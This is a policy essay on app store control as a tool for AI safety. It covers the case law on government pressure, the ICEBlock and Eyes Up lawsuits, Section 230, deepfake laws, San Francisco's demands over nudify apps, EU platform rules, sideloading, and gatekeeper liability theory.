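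## What may governments lawfully demand of the stores?

American officials may ask Apple and Google to remove an app and may criticise them for refusing, but they may not threaten the companies to suppress lawful speech. An app maker who thinks this has happened will struggle to prove it, because the store can nearly always point to one of its own rules that the app broke.

Legislatures can instead make a store liable for the apps it carries. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, blocks most lawsuits against stores over the apps they carry, and San Francisco has tried to avoid it by objecting to the payments the stores process. The European Union gives the stores clearer duties but also limits what Apple may refuse.

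### Persuasion and coercion

The leading American case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban anything, so it sent wholesalers lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what the wholesaler had done. One wholesaler stopped selling the listed books, and four paperback publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, although the commission said it was only giving advice.

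An app maker is in much the same position as those publishers. Officials pressure the distributor, which loses little by dropping one title and has no strong reason to fight for it.

The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) involved insurers instead of a distributor. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, wanted them to stop doing business with gun groups. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, she could investigate any insurer in the state and refer it for prosecution. The NRA alleged that she offered Lloyd's, an insurance market, leniency over unrelated breaches if it cut ties with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion. They also confirmed that officials may express their views forcefully and try to persuade companies to share them.

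According to the Congressional Research Service, several appeals courts use four factors to tell persuasion from coercion: the official's wording and tone, their regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor decides a case, and a threat of future regulation can count as coercion.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, made such cases harder to win. Two states and five social media users alleged that the Biden administration had pushed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether officials had gone too far. It found that the platforms had "independent incentives to moderate content" and often used their own judgement, and that the lower courts had not linked specific removals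 to specific pressure.

A developer who wants an injunction must show "a real and immediate threat of repeated injury", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Murthy v. Missouri*. Proof that officials caused a past removal is not enough. A developer seeking damages would not have to show a future threat, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people cannot sue individual federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. A developer with a complaint about the federal government is therefore mostly limited to seeking an injunction.

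The developer also lacks access to the best evidence, because only the store and the officials know what they said to each other. A store that has publicly cited safety as its reason is unlikely to admit that it acted out of fear of the officials.

### The lawsuits over ICEBlock and Eyes Up

Joshua Aaron, the developer of ICEBlock, sued Attorney General Pam Bondi and other officials in Washington on 8 December 2025. He did not sue Apple, although the complaint accuses the company of giving in to political pressure (Michigan Public, 2025). The *Amended Complaint* (2026) opens with Bondi's announcement of the demand, which ended "and Apple did so", and Aaron's lawyers treat this as an admission.

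The government's defence follows *Murthy*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*, the government argues that Aaron merely assumes official criticism caused the removal and has not separated the effect of that criticism from Apple's own reasons. It also denies that any official said anything a reasonable person would take as a threat. Aaron replies that four officials publicly warned of an investigation, and that he dropped plans for an Android version as a result. The government repeated its standing argument in its *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026) on 24 April. Judge Dabney Friedrich had not ruled on the motion when the docket was last updated, on 16 November.

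The makers of the video archive Eyes Up sued later and have already won. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the April ruling by Judge Jorge Alonso in Chicago, which also covered a Facebook group. Alonso gave three reasons for tracing the removals to the government:

- Apple and Facebook had already reviewed the material and found it acceptable. Apple knew what Eyes Up was for and had seen videos on it when it approved the app in August 2025.
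- Both companies changed their minds immediately after officials contacted them.
- Officials then publicly took credit.

Alonso also found that the officials had probably coerced the companies by demanding the removals instead of requesting them, and by hinting at prosecution. The judge relied on a 2015 appeals court decision about a sheriff who pressed credit card companies to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site. The appeals court found coercion even though the sheriff had no power over those companies.

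The government lost its motion to dismiss on 4 August (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Rosado v. Bondi*). On 12 November it agreed to a permanent injunction (FIRE, *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app*).

Two of Alonso's reasons apply to ICEBlock at least as well as to Eyes Up, because Apple had approved ICEBlock too and Bondi's boast named it. But Apple has a stronger independent reason for removing the app in Aaron's case, because ICEBlock showed where officers were and Apple removed it soon after the Dallas shooting. Friedrich also does not have to follow the Backpage decision, which binds only courts in three Midwestern states. I expect Aaron to get past the first stage because Bondi herself described cause and effect, but the case is closer than the one over Eyes Up.

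Winning a case against the government may not return an app to the store. Apple was not a party to the Eyes Up case, so the judge could stop officials from pressing Apple but did not order Apple to reverse its decision. The settlement requires the government to tell Apple about the ruling, according to Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). The app's creator had earlier appealed to Apple and lost. In mid-November, Eyes Up was available from Google Play and its own website, but Focal News did not list the App Store.

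### How the senators' letter about Grok compares

The three Democratic senators who wrote to Apple and Google in January 2026 also wanted the stores to remove particular apps. Their letter looks very different under the four factors:

| Factor | Bondi's demand over ICEBlock | The senators' letter about Grok and X |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A demand, in Bondi's own description | A request, with arguments |
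| Power over the stores | Led the department that prosecutes federal crimes and was suing Apple | None individually; could propose laws and call for hearings |
| How Apple responded | Removed the app the same day | Kept both apps and replied three weeks later |
| Consequences mentioned | Hints of prosecution, as Alonso read similar statements | Damage to the stores' claim that they keep users safe |

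In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), a federal appeals court held that Senator Elizabeth Warren had probably not coerced Amazon by sending a letter asking it to stop promoting a book about Covid-19. Warren had no power to punish Amazon on her own, and Amazon did not seem to feel threatened. Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) is a similar request.

The material also differed. Some of the images Grok made were probably illegal, especially those of children, whereas the government did not argue that the content on Eyes Up lacked constitutional protection. But the senators asked the stores to remove all of X, including millions of lawful posts. If an official with real power over Apple had made that demand and threatened to punish a refusal, the illegal images would not have justified suppressing the lawful posts.

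In other respects the two episodes are alike. In both, officials told the store that an app broke the store's own rules and asked for its removal without a court order. The developers had no hearing before the officials acted. If Apple had removed X the next day, Musk could have made the same complaint as Aaron and would have had the same difficulty proving why Apple acted.

The senators will also soon have more power because, as Sherman notes, Democrats will control the Senate, and a committee chair can issue subpoenas and advance bills. The same letter would still be lawful in 2027, but adding a sentence that linked a store's refusal to a new tax or an antitrust bill would be riskier than in January 2026.

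### Section 230 and its limits

A prosecutor may openly threaten a company that is breaking a valid law. Whether a prosecutor may threaten a store therefore depends on which laws the store can break by carrying someone else's app.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It overrides conflicting state laws but does not protect against federal criminal charges. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026) explains that courts have often applied it to app stores because the stores distribute what other developers upload. A separate part of the law protects a service that removes material in good faith, so stores have strong protection whether they leave an app up or take it down.

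The protection can apply even when the harm is serious. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed a class action that sought $32.8 billion from Apple over child sexual abuse material on its iCloud photo storage (Chawake, 2026, *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple*). The judge said protecting children was up to lawmakers (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*). The case did not involve the App Store, but Apple could make much the same argument about an app.

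Section 230 does not protect a company's own words or conduct, so plaintiffs look for something the store did itself. One current lawsuit accuses Apple of failing to warn customers about fraudulent cryptocurrency wallets in the App Store. Apple has asked the court to dismiss the case, saying the plaintiffs want to hold it responsible for other people's crimes (Law360's *Apple Wants Fake Crypto Wallet Apps Suit Tossed*). A false promise about how carefully a store checks its apps could also support a claim.

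Payment processing is the most promising target. In September 2025 Judge Edward Davila, in California, let parts of several lawsuits against Apple, Google and Meta proceed. The plaintiffs had bought virtual chips in casino-style apps, and the companies had taken a share of the money. Davila held that a company is not acting as a publisher when it processes such payments, but he allowed the companies to appeal immediately.

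An earlier appeals court ruling, *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), supports this distinction. The court let the city fine rental websites for taking bookings for unlicensed homes. The websites could leave the listings up, provided they checked each booking against the city's register. Apple and Google could object that there is no register of nudify apps, so they would have to inspect what every app does. Section 230 was meant to make that kind of monitoring unnecessary. The objection is much weaker once a city has sent them a list of these apps.

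### Two laws on sexual deepfakes

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required certain platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

The Act probably has little effect on the stores. It covers services that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, and services that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. X clearly belongs to the first group. A lawyer could argue that an app store does too, since the Act counts games as user-generated content and outside developers supply the apps. But the Act requires covered services to remove images, and a nudify app contains no image of the victim until somebody makes one. A woman could therefore use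 the Act to make X delete a fake picture of her, but not to make Apple remove the app that produced it.

According to the legislature's analysis of *AB 621*, California's 2025 bill, it extends liability to "those who facilitate" the creation or distribution of deepfake pornography and gives public prosecutors stronger powers. The law covers anyone who knowingly facilitates such conduct or recklessly aids or abets it. A store should not be liable merely for carrying an app that unexpectedly makes nude pictures. It faces a much greater risk of liability if it keeps selling subscriptions to the app after someone has shown it the pictures.

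### San Francisco's demand

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, had spent two years suing the people who run nudify websites. In June 2025 one company agreed to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again (San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025)). By February 2026 the lawsuit had produced two settlements and closed 11 websites in California, according to Indicator, and Chiu was calling for others to help. Pursuing operators one at a time is slow, and many of them are abroad. Apple and Google are easier to find, and each deals with many developers.

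On 16 July 2026 Chiu sent both companies legal notices naming 13 apps, eight on the App Store and five on Google Play. According to TechSpot, Chiu demanded that the companies remove the apps, stop processing payments for their developers and introduce recurring reviews to catch replacements. The companies had 28 days to explain how they would comply.

In the notices, Chiu accused Apple and Google of "aiding and abetting" the sale of the images because customers paid through the stores and the stores kept a share, according to the ABA Journal. He did not argue that hosting a nudify app was enough to make a store liable. He also said the companies had known about their role in these payments for almost a year (InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026)), which matters because California's law depends on what a company knew. Chiu may have been counting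 from August 2025, when state attorneys general wrote to search and payment companies about deepfake pornography (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025)).

TechSpot reports a possible penalty of at least $25,000 per violation, while Malwarebytes says it could be up to $25,000. The total depends on what a court counts as one violation. At $25,000 each, counting each of 13 apps as one violation would bring the total to $325,000, a negligible sum for either company. If each sale counted separately, 10,000 sales would bring it to $250 million.

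Five of the 13 apps were on Google Play and eight were on the App Store. Google said it had removed all five, suspended hundreds of others with nudifying features and restricted related search terms. Apple removed three of its eight, began closing those developers' accounts and said it was contacting four other developers. Malwarebytes concluded that ten of the 13 apps were still available, but that count overlooks Google's removals, and at most five were left, all on the App Store.

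The deadline passed on 13 August without any publicly known lawsuit or settlement. Chiu may have been satisfied with the replies, may still be negotiating or may doubt that a court would accept the payments argument. By 9 September, the city had turned at least some of its attention to advertising, when Chiu wrote to Meta about ads linked to AI-generated child sexual abuse material (Chiu 2026, *Letter to C.J. Mahoney*).

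A lawsuit would be useful even if the city lost, because it would show whether Section 230 protects the stores' payment systems. If the city won, other California prosecutors could use the same argument. But the argument would not cover free apps or apps that earn money from advertising. Developers could also avoid it by sending customers to their own websites to pay, which American iPhone apps are already allowed to do. The stores could then lose both the income and the liability while the app stayed available.

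In May 2026, according to Sherman, UltraViolet Action and more than 50 other organisations asked state attorneys general to investigate the stores and take legal action against them over deepfake abuse. A later letter from the group had over 12,000 signatures. Sherman cites Meta's $17 billion settlement with the states in August as evidence of what attorneys general can achieve. Their best-known lawsuits over sexual deepfakes, such as those of Virginia and Oregon, are against the company that made the tool. No attorney general is publicly known to have sued Apple or Google over nudify apps.

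### The European Union's rules

European law gives stores similar but conditional protection. Under the Digital Services Act, a store is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it can become liable if it learns of the content and does not act quickly. A notice from the public counts as knowledge if a careful company could see that the content is illegal without detailed legal analysis. The Berlin regulator's notices about DeepSeek raised a difficult legal question about data transfers, so Apple and Google could refuse them fairly safely. A notice about an app that advertises that it can digitally undress women should be much harder to refuse, especially now that the EU has banned AI nudification tools.

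The Act also protects developers. A store that removes an app because it is illegal or breaches the store's terms must give the developer specific reasons and a free internal appeal, which software alone may not decide. If that fails, the developer can go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding, or to court. An expulsion letter as vague as the one Phillip Shoemaker described would probably break these rules if Apple sent it to a developer in Europe.

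The EU classes the App Store and Google Play as very large platforms, which gives them further duties. Like X, they must file yearly risk assessments. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In October 2025 the Commission asked both companies how they stop users, including children, from downloading harmful apps, and specifically mentioned nudify apps. The request does not imply a breach. It covered the stores' whole system for finding such apps, which makes it more useful than a demand to remove 13 of them.

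The Digital Markets Act, by contrast, lets Apple restrict apps from rival stores on iPhones in the EU only as far as necessary to protect the phone and its users' security. It also requires Apple to offer developers fair and non-discriminatory terms in its own App Store. In February 2025 a rival store released a pornography app called Hot Tub for European iPhones. Apple objected publicly, but its security check gave it no grounds to refuse the app.

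Hot Tub was legal, and the law stopped Apple from deciding by its own taste what European adults could install. Someone who sees Apple as the main defence against harmful apps will still regard the app's availability as a failure. Illegal apps don't get this protection in rival stores, because the Digital Services Act applies there too. But a small store has fewer duties than Apple and probably far fewer staff to carry them out.

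### Is a legal duty better than informal pressure?

People who prefer legal duties say that a law is public and that those it affects can challenge it. For example, Texas's law on age checks by app stores is public, and so are the objections to it. In June 2026 a conservative group was arguing before the Supreme Court that the law "unconstitutionally intrudes" on family life, according to MediaPost's *App Store Restrictions Violate Parental Rights, Conservative Group Argues* (2026). Apple's exchanges with the Justice Department about ICEBlock, by contrast, are not fully public.

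San Francisco's demand shows that this can make little difference in practice. Chiu cited a public law, but Google removed all five apps before any judge had considered whether they broke it, and their developers got no more of a hearing than Aaron did. A store has the same reason to give in quickly to a credible legal threat as to an improper one. Developers therefore have to rely on rules like the European ones for a chance to appeal, since those apply to the store's decision whatever prompted it.

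Informal pressure also works faster than formal investigations. X and xAI changed Grok within weeks, while the British and European investigations are still undecided. A ruling a year later is of little use to someone whose fake nude picture is spreading. That is a good reason to let officials make requests, provided they do not threaten anyone for refusing.

The most serious objection to liability is that it would make stores remove too many apps. If an app earns $50,000 a year, Apple's commission at the small-business rate is $7,500, so a single $25,000 penalty would cost Apple more than three years of income from the app. Removing the app would cost Apple almost nothing, so a cautious lawyer would advise it even if the app was probably lawful and the developer would lose the whole business.

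Something like this happened in 2018, after Congress passed a law reducing Section 230's protection for services that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, closed its entire American personals section, although most people used it lawfully. Three years later, a government audit found that federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once.

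Even without such liability, developers already complain that the stores remove too many apps. In April 2026 a chatbot startup sued Apple for removing several of its apps and withholding more than $500,000 in revenue. According to Hoodline (2026), the startup said Apple had given it only vague reasons. This is one side's account, and the apps may have broken the rules. But the startup had to sue for breach of contract to get anyone outside Apple to review the removals, and few small developers can afford a lawsuit.

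The risk depends on how a legislature writes the duty. A law against carrying any app that "could" make a nude image would threaten ordinary photo editors, since a store cannot tell whether the person in a picture has consented. Far fewer apps would be at risk if the law only barred stores from continuing to sell an app after receiving proof of what it does. But stores would then have a reason not to test their apps, because they would be liable only for what they know. California helps address this by including recklessness, since a company that deliberately avoids looking may be reckless.

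A duty to test would deal with the problem more directly. A legislature could require the stores to sample AI image apps regularly, as Daffalla and colleagues recommend, to act on clear evidence within a fixed time, and to give developers reasons and an independent appeal. It could protect a store that does all this from penalties for the apps it still misses, which would give the store less reason to remove every doubtful app.

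Legislatures could also require officials to publish any request they make to a store about a particular app, except during active criminal investigations. The senators published theirs with no harm to themselves. If the Justice Department had been required to publish its request in October 2025, Aaron would have known what it told Apple and would have had far better evidence for his lawsuit.

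## Which AI harms can a store not reach?

Apple and Google can act only on AI products that people use through a phone app. These include most nudify and companion apps, although some also have a website. The companies have little power over misuse of models through websites and APIs, models that people run on their own computers, AI agents that work inside companies, or models that a laboratory never releases. Stricter app review would not help in these cases, because nobody has to submit an app.

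| Harm | Usual route | What a store can do | Who else can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Apps, websites, privately run models | Remove the apps | Model suppliers, web hosts, prosecutors |
| Companion characters unsuitable for children | Apps and websites | Remove the app or raise its rating | Developers, regulators |
| Careless handling of personal data | Apps and websites | Require disclosure, reject the app | Data protection authorities |
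| Fraud or malicious code written with a model | Websites, APIs and some apps | Very little | Model suppliers, police |
| Misuse of an open-weight model on a private computer | None that involves a store | Nothing | The model's developer before publication, prosecutors afterwards |
| Damage by an agent inside a company | The company's own systems | Nothing | The company, the model supplier |
| Failure or misuse of an unreleased model | The laboratory's own systems | Nothing | The laboratory, governments |

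Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of an open-weight model, because the developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights. The developer cannot withdraw the copies or see what people do with them. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, so South Koreans could still run it privately while the company's app was unavailable for download in 2025. The private copy was arguably safer than the app, because the regulator was worried about data going abroad and a model on someone's own computer need not send any.

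An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, for example by reading files, writing code and running it. A company gives its agents access to its own servers and accounts. An employee might check on an agent through a phone app, but the agent would keep working if Apple or Google removed that app. A laboratory can also use an unreleased model in its own research for months without offering the public anything that Apple or Google could review.

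### Apps and browsers

The more people already use chatbots in a browser, or would switch to one, the less power the stores have over chatbots.

Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* (2026) reports that ten leading AI assistants had a combined US audience of more than 200 million at the end of 2025. Of these people, 110 million used only apps, and about 16% used both apps and the web. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* (2026), a summary of the same research, gives the number who used both as 34 million. That implies a total of about 212 million, of whom some 68 million, or just under a third, used only the web. At the start of 2024, more people used only the web (nearly 30 million) than used only apps (13 million).

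The total adds up ten audiences, so it counts some people more than once. Someone who used ChatGPT's app and Gemini's website would appear once as an app-only user and once as a web-only user. The real share of people who use both apps and websites is therefore probably higher than 16%, and those people would hardly notice losing one app.

ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users worldwide in May 2026, according to *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). But Sensor Tower (2026) describes the rapid growth of Anthropic's chatbot Claude as led by its web presence, so a store would have less power over Claude than over a product that people use mainly on their phones.

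These figures describe what people do now, and most of the 110 million app-only users could switch to a website at any time. The figures also count people rather than harm, and they leave out a fraudster who sends thousands of requests through an API.

### One model, two apps

The wrapper app that produced a topless picture in April used a model from xAI, whose own Grok app had refused such requests. According to the Tech Transparency Project, the wrapper first disclosed to the tester that xAI might process the upload. It therefore seems to have followed Apple's rule on disclosing third-party AI but broken the one on pornography.

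The developer tightened the moderation settings, renamed the app and raised its age rating from 16+ to 18+, but he kept using xAI's model. Neither xAI nor SpaceX answered the group's questions.

The most likely explanation is that xAI had put its safeguards in the Grok app rather than in the model itself. Developers who bought API access would then have received weaker filters or the option to weaken them, which would explain why this developer had settings to tighten. The evidence is thin because it comes from one wrapper app and image filters often work inconsistently. The two apps may also have used different versions of the model.

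If the explanation is right, Apple's negotiations with xAI in January improved one product, but anyone could still buy access to the model behind it and build another. A safeguard at xAI would cover every wrapper app and any website that calls the same model, so for this kind of harm the model supplier is a much better place to start than the app.

Apps would still need review even if model suppliers had to follow rules. The developer of a nudify app can run an open-weight model on a rented server, so no supplier can refuse its requests. Suppliers also see only the requests an app sends, whereas Apple and Google can see how a developer describes the app, what it charges for and which customers complain.

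Apple could ask every developer which outside model an app calls. When one wrapper app fails a test, Apple's reviewers could then check the others that use the same model. Apple could also have made safeguards in xAI's API a condition of keeping Grok in the App Store. It is doubtful whether Apple's guidelines cover a service that xAI sells to other developers, but xAI would have had a strong reason to agree.

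### Sideloading on Android

Besides using a browser, Android owners can avoid the stores by sideloading apps. Google's requirement that developers register their identity took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. The first phase covers apps from seven stores, including Google Play and Samsung's. Simons (2026) reported in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that the worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 and that Google plans to extend the requirement to every source of apps over several months.

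The requirement applies to certified phones, which come with Google's services. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, estimates that these phones make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

People can still install an unregistered app, but not immediately. Simons says the phone's owner must turn on a setting for developers, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. The owner can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Android Authority reports that switching the permission off later also blocks updates to those apps.

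Google designed the process to frustrate scammers who talk a victim through an installation, and a day's wait might also put off a teenager acting on impulse. But an owner who chooses the indefinite option waits only once and can then install more unregistered apps without delay.

For AI harms, the greater weakness is that Google checks the developer's identity but not what the app does. A registered developer can offer a nudify app on a website, with no content review and no waiting period for the customer. Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs, so the registration requirement will directly block very few installs.

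The value of registering Android developers depends on what Google does with their names. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) describes the aim as stopping "malicious actors from hiding behind anonymity to release harmful apps". If Google counts nudify apps as harmful, it could block a known offender's apps from every source, which removal from Google Play cannot do. If Google counts only malware and fraud, registration will mainly help victims and prosecutors find out whom to sue or prosecute.

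### Rival stores on the iPhone

Apple now allows rival app stores in Japan and Brazil as well as the European Union, according to its *About alternative app distribution*. Apple's *Operating an alternative app marketplace in the EU* still requires anyone who wants to run one to get Apple's authorisation, and every app has to pass notarisation, the narrower check that replaces full app review.

Apple's *Changes to iOS in Japan* sets out what notarisation covers. An app must describe itself and its costs accurately, work without serious bugs, not promote physical harm, not spread malware, and not collect private data without the user's knowledge. Apple uses both software and staff to check this. The rival store decides what content is acceptable, except for content that promotes physical harm.

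Apple could not keep the pornography app Hot Tub off European iPhones, for example. MacRumors' *EU's AltStore Gets First Native iOS Pornography App* (2025) called it the first dedicated pornography app made for the iPhone. AltStore PAL, the rival store that carried it, advertised it as "the world's 1st Apple-approved porn app" because Apple had notarised it. Apple replied that it did not approve of Hot Tub and that the European Commission required it to allow the app, according to RTÉ's *Apple raises concern over first porn app on iPhone under EU rules*.

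After Apple lost its veto, other stores could still refuse to carry Hot Tub. Epic Games, which had given AltStore financial support, kept pornography out of its own European store. Each rival store can set its own standards, but an adult who wants a particular app needs only one store that accepts it, so the most permissive store affects access more than the average one does.

Children may be better protected from such apps than this suggests. Apple leaves apps with pornography unrated, and they can't be installed on a phone if a parent has turned on age restrictions. When developers disclose the content, this protects children better than the App Store's own ratings, which allowed dozens of nudify apps onto a 13-year-old's account.

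A nudify app would be a harder case than Hot Tub. One that posed as a language tutor would fail the accuracy test if Apple noticed. One that openly undressed adults in photos might pass every notarisation check, because the harm to the person pictured is not physical. Such tools are now illegal in the EU, so the rival store has a reason to refuse them whatever Apple decides. Japan opened the iPhone to other stores in December 2025, and AltStore PAL started there immediately, according to iDrop News' *Big in Japan*. Apple (2025) warned at the time that apps from these stores might contain harmful material, citing Europe's pornography apps as an example.

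Apple can still shut an app out of rival stores when it has grounds to. In July 2025 iPhone owners found they could no longer install iTorrent, a file-sharing app, from AltStore PAL because Apple had withdrawn the developer's right to distribute it. For weeks neither the developer nor the store knew why, until Apple told the news site TorrentFreak that it was complying with sanctions-related rules. TorrentFreak's *Apple Revokes EU Distribution Rights for Torrent Client* adds that the developer lived in Malta but reportedly had a Russian developer account. Apple also says that in Japan it will stop an installed app from opening if it finds known malware in it. Apple therefore has the technical means to block a dangerous AI app from a rival store, but competition law and its own notarisation rules determine when it may do so.

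### What people do after a removal

Someone who can no longer install an app may open its website, choose a similar app or give up. Harm falls only if people give up or move to something safer. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many users of a removed AI app take each option, although analytics firms probably have enough data to estimate them.

DeepSeek was the third most downloaded AI app worldwide in 2025, according to Sensor Tower, despite leaving the stores in Italy and suspending downloads in South Korea for about two months. It could therefore do well without two medium-sized markets for part of the year, but worldwide figures don't show what Italians and South Koreans did when they could not get the app.

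People change chatbots quickly when they want to. In March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT for five days, and ChatGPT's uninstalls rose to roughly three times their usual level the following week, according to Huang. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in a year, according to Apptopia data reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). These people chose to leave, so they may not behave like people who lose an app. Still, many users of a removed chatbot would probably install a rival instead of using the removed one in a browser, and the removal works if that rival has better safeguards.

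When a store removes one nudify app, customers can often find another in the same search results. If four of the first ten results work, roughly the share in the April test, and Apple removes one, the customer still has three to choose from. Removing apps one at a time may therefore achieve very little until the store has cleared most of them from its search results.

Talkie would make a good test, because Apple removed it and Google did not. Researchers could compare iPhone visits to Talkie's website before and after the removal, and check whether downloads of other companion apps rose on iPhones but not on Android. If the number of extra web visitors was about the same as the number of people who would normally have installed the app, Apple mostly moved users to the website.

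Some users might end up on websites with fewer protections than the apps had. In January, X's limits on Grok's image tools did not apply to Grok's website. Age ratings and parental approval of downloads do not apply to websites either, so a parent who relied on them would also need a web filter.

Removing an app from a store still helps when there are other ways to get it. A store gives an app a search listing, advertising, a payment system that already has the customer's card, and the appearance of having passed a check. Without these, a pupil who wants to humiliate a classmate has to find a website and trust an unknown operator with the picture, and some will lose interest. Convenience seems to matter a lot, since the CMA found that nearly all iPhone owners who had tried other ways of getting apps still relied mainly on the App Store.

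How much harm this inconvenience prevents depends on who causes the harm. If fake nudes in schools come mostly from pupils acting on a whim, deterring half of them might prevent about half of the pictures. Fraud and cyberattacks are different, because a few determined people can do most of the damage. A store could deter 99% of a model's casual users without affecting those few, who can use an API or run an open-weight model. Companion apps fall somewhere in between. A child who has never talked to a companion character is unlikely to search for it on the web, but one who has talked to it every day for months may well look for it there.

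## Is control over distribution a dependable tool for AI safety?

Control over distribution could become a fairly dependable tool against nudify apps. It is a useful backup against large chatbots, because governments can also punish the companies behind them. It does almost nothing about the dangerous capabilities of the most advanced AI models. Apple and Google are least dependable when enforcing a rule would cost them a lot of money or anger a government.

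### When does enforcement through a gatekeeper work?

The standard account of gatekeepers grew out of cases about lawyers and accountants. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly profit from, but could stop by refusing to cooperate. For example, an accountant who won't sign false accounts can prevent a fraud before prosecutors learn of it.

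Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for such liability and applies them to internet companies. In plainer words, they are:

- The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a government can realistically impose on wrongdoers don't deter it.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
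- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also took account of the cost to innocent third parties, such as honest clients who have to put up with more checks.

Under the condition about incentives, a weak incentive counts in favour of using the gatekeeper, because Kraakman was deciding when to impose a legal duty. If Apple already had a strong incentive to find nudify apps, a law requiring it to do so would add cost and little else. But anyone relying on Apple and Google to protect the public voluntarily needs them to have a strong incentive.

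*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, applies a stricter test. It argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, combined with penalties on the wrongdoers, it deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to show. The article is about corporate wrongdoing, but nobody has shown this for app stores either.

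App stores do have one advantage over accountants, who are reluctant to refuse a company because it can replace them. Van Loo (2020) argues in *The New Gatekeepers* that very large firms are stronger enforcers because the businesses they police depend on them. The maker of a photo editor depends on Apple in this way. This is less true of the makers of ChatGPT and X, whose apps many iPhone customers would miss.

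| Condition | Nudify apps | A large chatbot | Dangerous capabilities of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct penalties fail | Mostly | Mostly not, but they are slow | Partly, since the damage could exceed what a company can pay |
| The store's own incentive is too weak | Yes | Yes, if the app is profitable or its owner powerful | Yes |
| The store can prevent the harm reliably | In its own store, if it tests apps | Only in the app | No |
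| The law can get the store to detect it at reasonable cost | Probably | Only for obvious failures | No |

### Nudify apps

The harm from nudify apps is serious and common. U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 15% of American public high school students knew of a nonconsensual AI-generated intimate image of someone at their school. In a 2025 survey, 6% of young people said they had been targets.

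Direct penalties have done little to stop nonconsensual deepfake nudes. The websites in San Francisco's lawsuit had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). A victim can rarely tell which website made a picture, because the pictures carry no identifying marks. GZERO Media's *San Francisco tackles nonconsensual deepfakes* reports that many of the tools' makers are outside the United States. Even a successful case may not deter the next operator. In a University of Chicago dissertation on gatekeepers, the legal scholar Huang discusses "judgment-proof" offenders, who have too little money for a larger fine to deter them.

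The stores' own incentives have also been too weak, since outsiders kept finding these apps with simple searches. California's AB 621, in effect since January 2026, is meant to strengthen those incentives. If someone sends a company evidence that it is providing services to an illegal deepfake operation, and the company is still doing so 30 days later, a court will presume that it acted knowingly or recklessly. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill gives the civil penalty as $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the company acted with malice. But the law doesn't apply to conduct that federal law protects, so its effect on Apple and Google depends on how courts read Section 230.

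Reliability is the hardest condition to meet. A store can find most apps that simply lack a nudity filter, but some developers hide from testers that their app can make nude images, and others also run a website outside the store's control. Huang adds that wrongdoers look for a lenient gatekeeper when there are several. A developer whom Apple expels can try Google Play, so strict enforcement by one store may move part of the problem to the other.

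### Large chatbots

Governments can punish the maker of a large chatbot directly, because the company has a known address, a lot of revenue and a reputation to protect. This weakens the case for making the store responsible under Kraakman's conditions. The store's main advantage is speed, as the Grok case showed.

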